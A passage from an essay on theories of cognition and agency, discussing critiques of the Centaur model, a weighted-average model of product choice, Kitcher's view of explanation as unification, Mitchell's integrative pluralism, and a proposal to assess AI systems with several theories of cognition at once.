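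*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that systems can behave alike even when the processes behind their behaviour differ. For example, the volunteers who count and those who remember both answer 15. It argues that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism identifies mental states by the roles they play, not by what they are made of. But functionalists normally include in those roles the way inner states affect one another, so matching people's answers wouldn't be enough for them either.

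The best answer to these critics is how Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products. Each product had good or bad ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur predicted people's choices much better than this rule did, so Binz and colleagues examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly. In these, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority.

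They therefore replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts all good ratings equally, and the other weights the experts' ratings by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. A scores 2 on the first strategy and 1.125 on the second, while B scores 3 and 0.875. Someone who gives the second strategy a weight of 0.9 rates A at 1.21 and B at 1.09, and so tends to choose A. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the tie-breaking rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7.

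The average is a theory that people can understand, and researchers found it with Centaur's help. But it explains only one experiment, and doing the same for 160 experiments would produce the kind of collection of separate theories that Newell complained about. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a first step towards a unified theory and leave the rest to future research. Orr and colleagues say that the 2024 version of the paper made a stronger claim and that the published version toned it down.

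Theories of choice can also help with prediction. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes two competitions to predict how people choose between gambles. Psychological models beat standard machine learning in the first, which provided 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, but machine learning won the second, which provided 210. Joshua Peterson and colleagues then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs. An unconstrained neural network predicted these choices better than every existing theory. A mixture of classic theories did equally well with much less data, so most of what the network had found was compatible with older ideas about utility and probability.

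### Unifying and integrating

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that explaining is a kind of unifying. On his account, scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, each with blanks to fill in. Expected utility theory supplies a pattern in which one fills in the options, probabilities and utilities, then derives the choice. Kitcher recognised that a bad pattern can easily cover many facts. "God wants this to be so, and whatever God wants is so" fits every fact, because anything can fill the blank. He therefore also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks.

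ACT-R does fairly well by this standard because its fixed times and memory equation apply to every task, though a modeller has considerable freedom in writing the rules. Stocco's test relied on a stringent part of the Common Model, its pattern of connections. Sutton's common model is less stringent because one can't derive any particular behaviour from it without specifying all four components. It unifies the vocabulary of several fields and a rough picture of what is inside an agent. Centaur unifies prediction across a wide range of experiments, but if it could have learned almost any regular behaviour, its success explains little by Kitcher's standard.

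Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, doubts that strict patterns alone can account for complicated systems. Her main example is how insects in a colony divide their work. One model explains this by genetic differences in how readily insects respond to a task, another by what each insect learns, and a third by where each insect is in the nest. Each model describes what would happen if one cause acted alone. Several causes may act in the same colony, so the models don't have to compete, and biologists have to work out how the causes combine in each case. Mitchell calls this approach integrative pluralism, and contrasts it with a pluralism in which each group of researchers answers its own question and ignores the others.

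This fits agency well. The tea-making volunteers looked in different places when their counting task was harder, so explaining their gaze takes a model of attention as well as one of eye movements. *Agency in Humans and AI* suggests why such combinations might be worth studying as a subject of their own. It lists seven capacities, from representing the world to learning and autonomy, and calls them a functional kind because they work together to let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. Even a sponge larva has some of them, since it can swim towards light and find somewhere to settle. If the capacities do form a functional kind, a theory of agency could explain how they depend on one another and leave the study of each one to specialists.

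Mitchell's pluralism still aims at one explanation for each case. Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, proposed in 2023 that researchers should use several theories of cognition at once, even where they describe the same thing differently. An AI system that looks safe under one theory might look dangerous under another. If three theories each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time.

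Expected utility theory, active inference and Ortega and Braun's formula probably wouldn't make independent mistakes. All three describe an agent with stable preferences over outcomes, so all three could be wrong about an agent whose preferences changed as it learned. In the worst case, using all three would reveal no more faults than using one. Disagreements between them would be more informative. For example, expected utility theory and active inference can predict different choices when the milk is only slightly more likely to be fresh than sour, so a researcher who uses both knows to observe what the agent chooses in that case.
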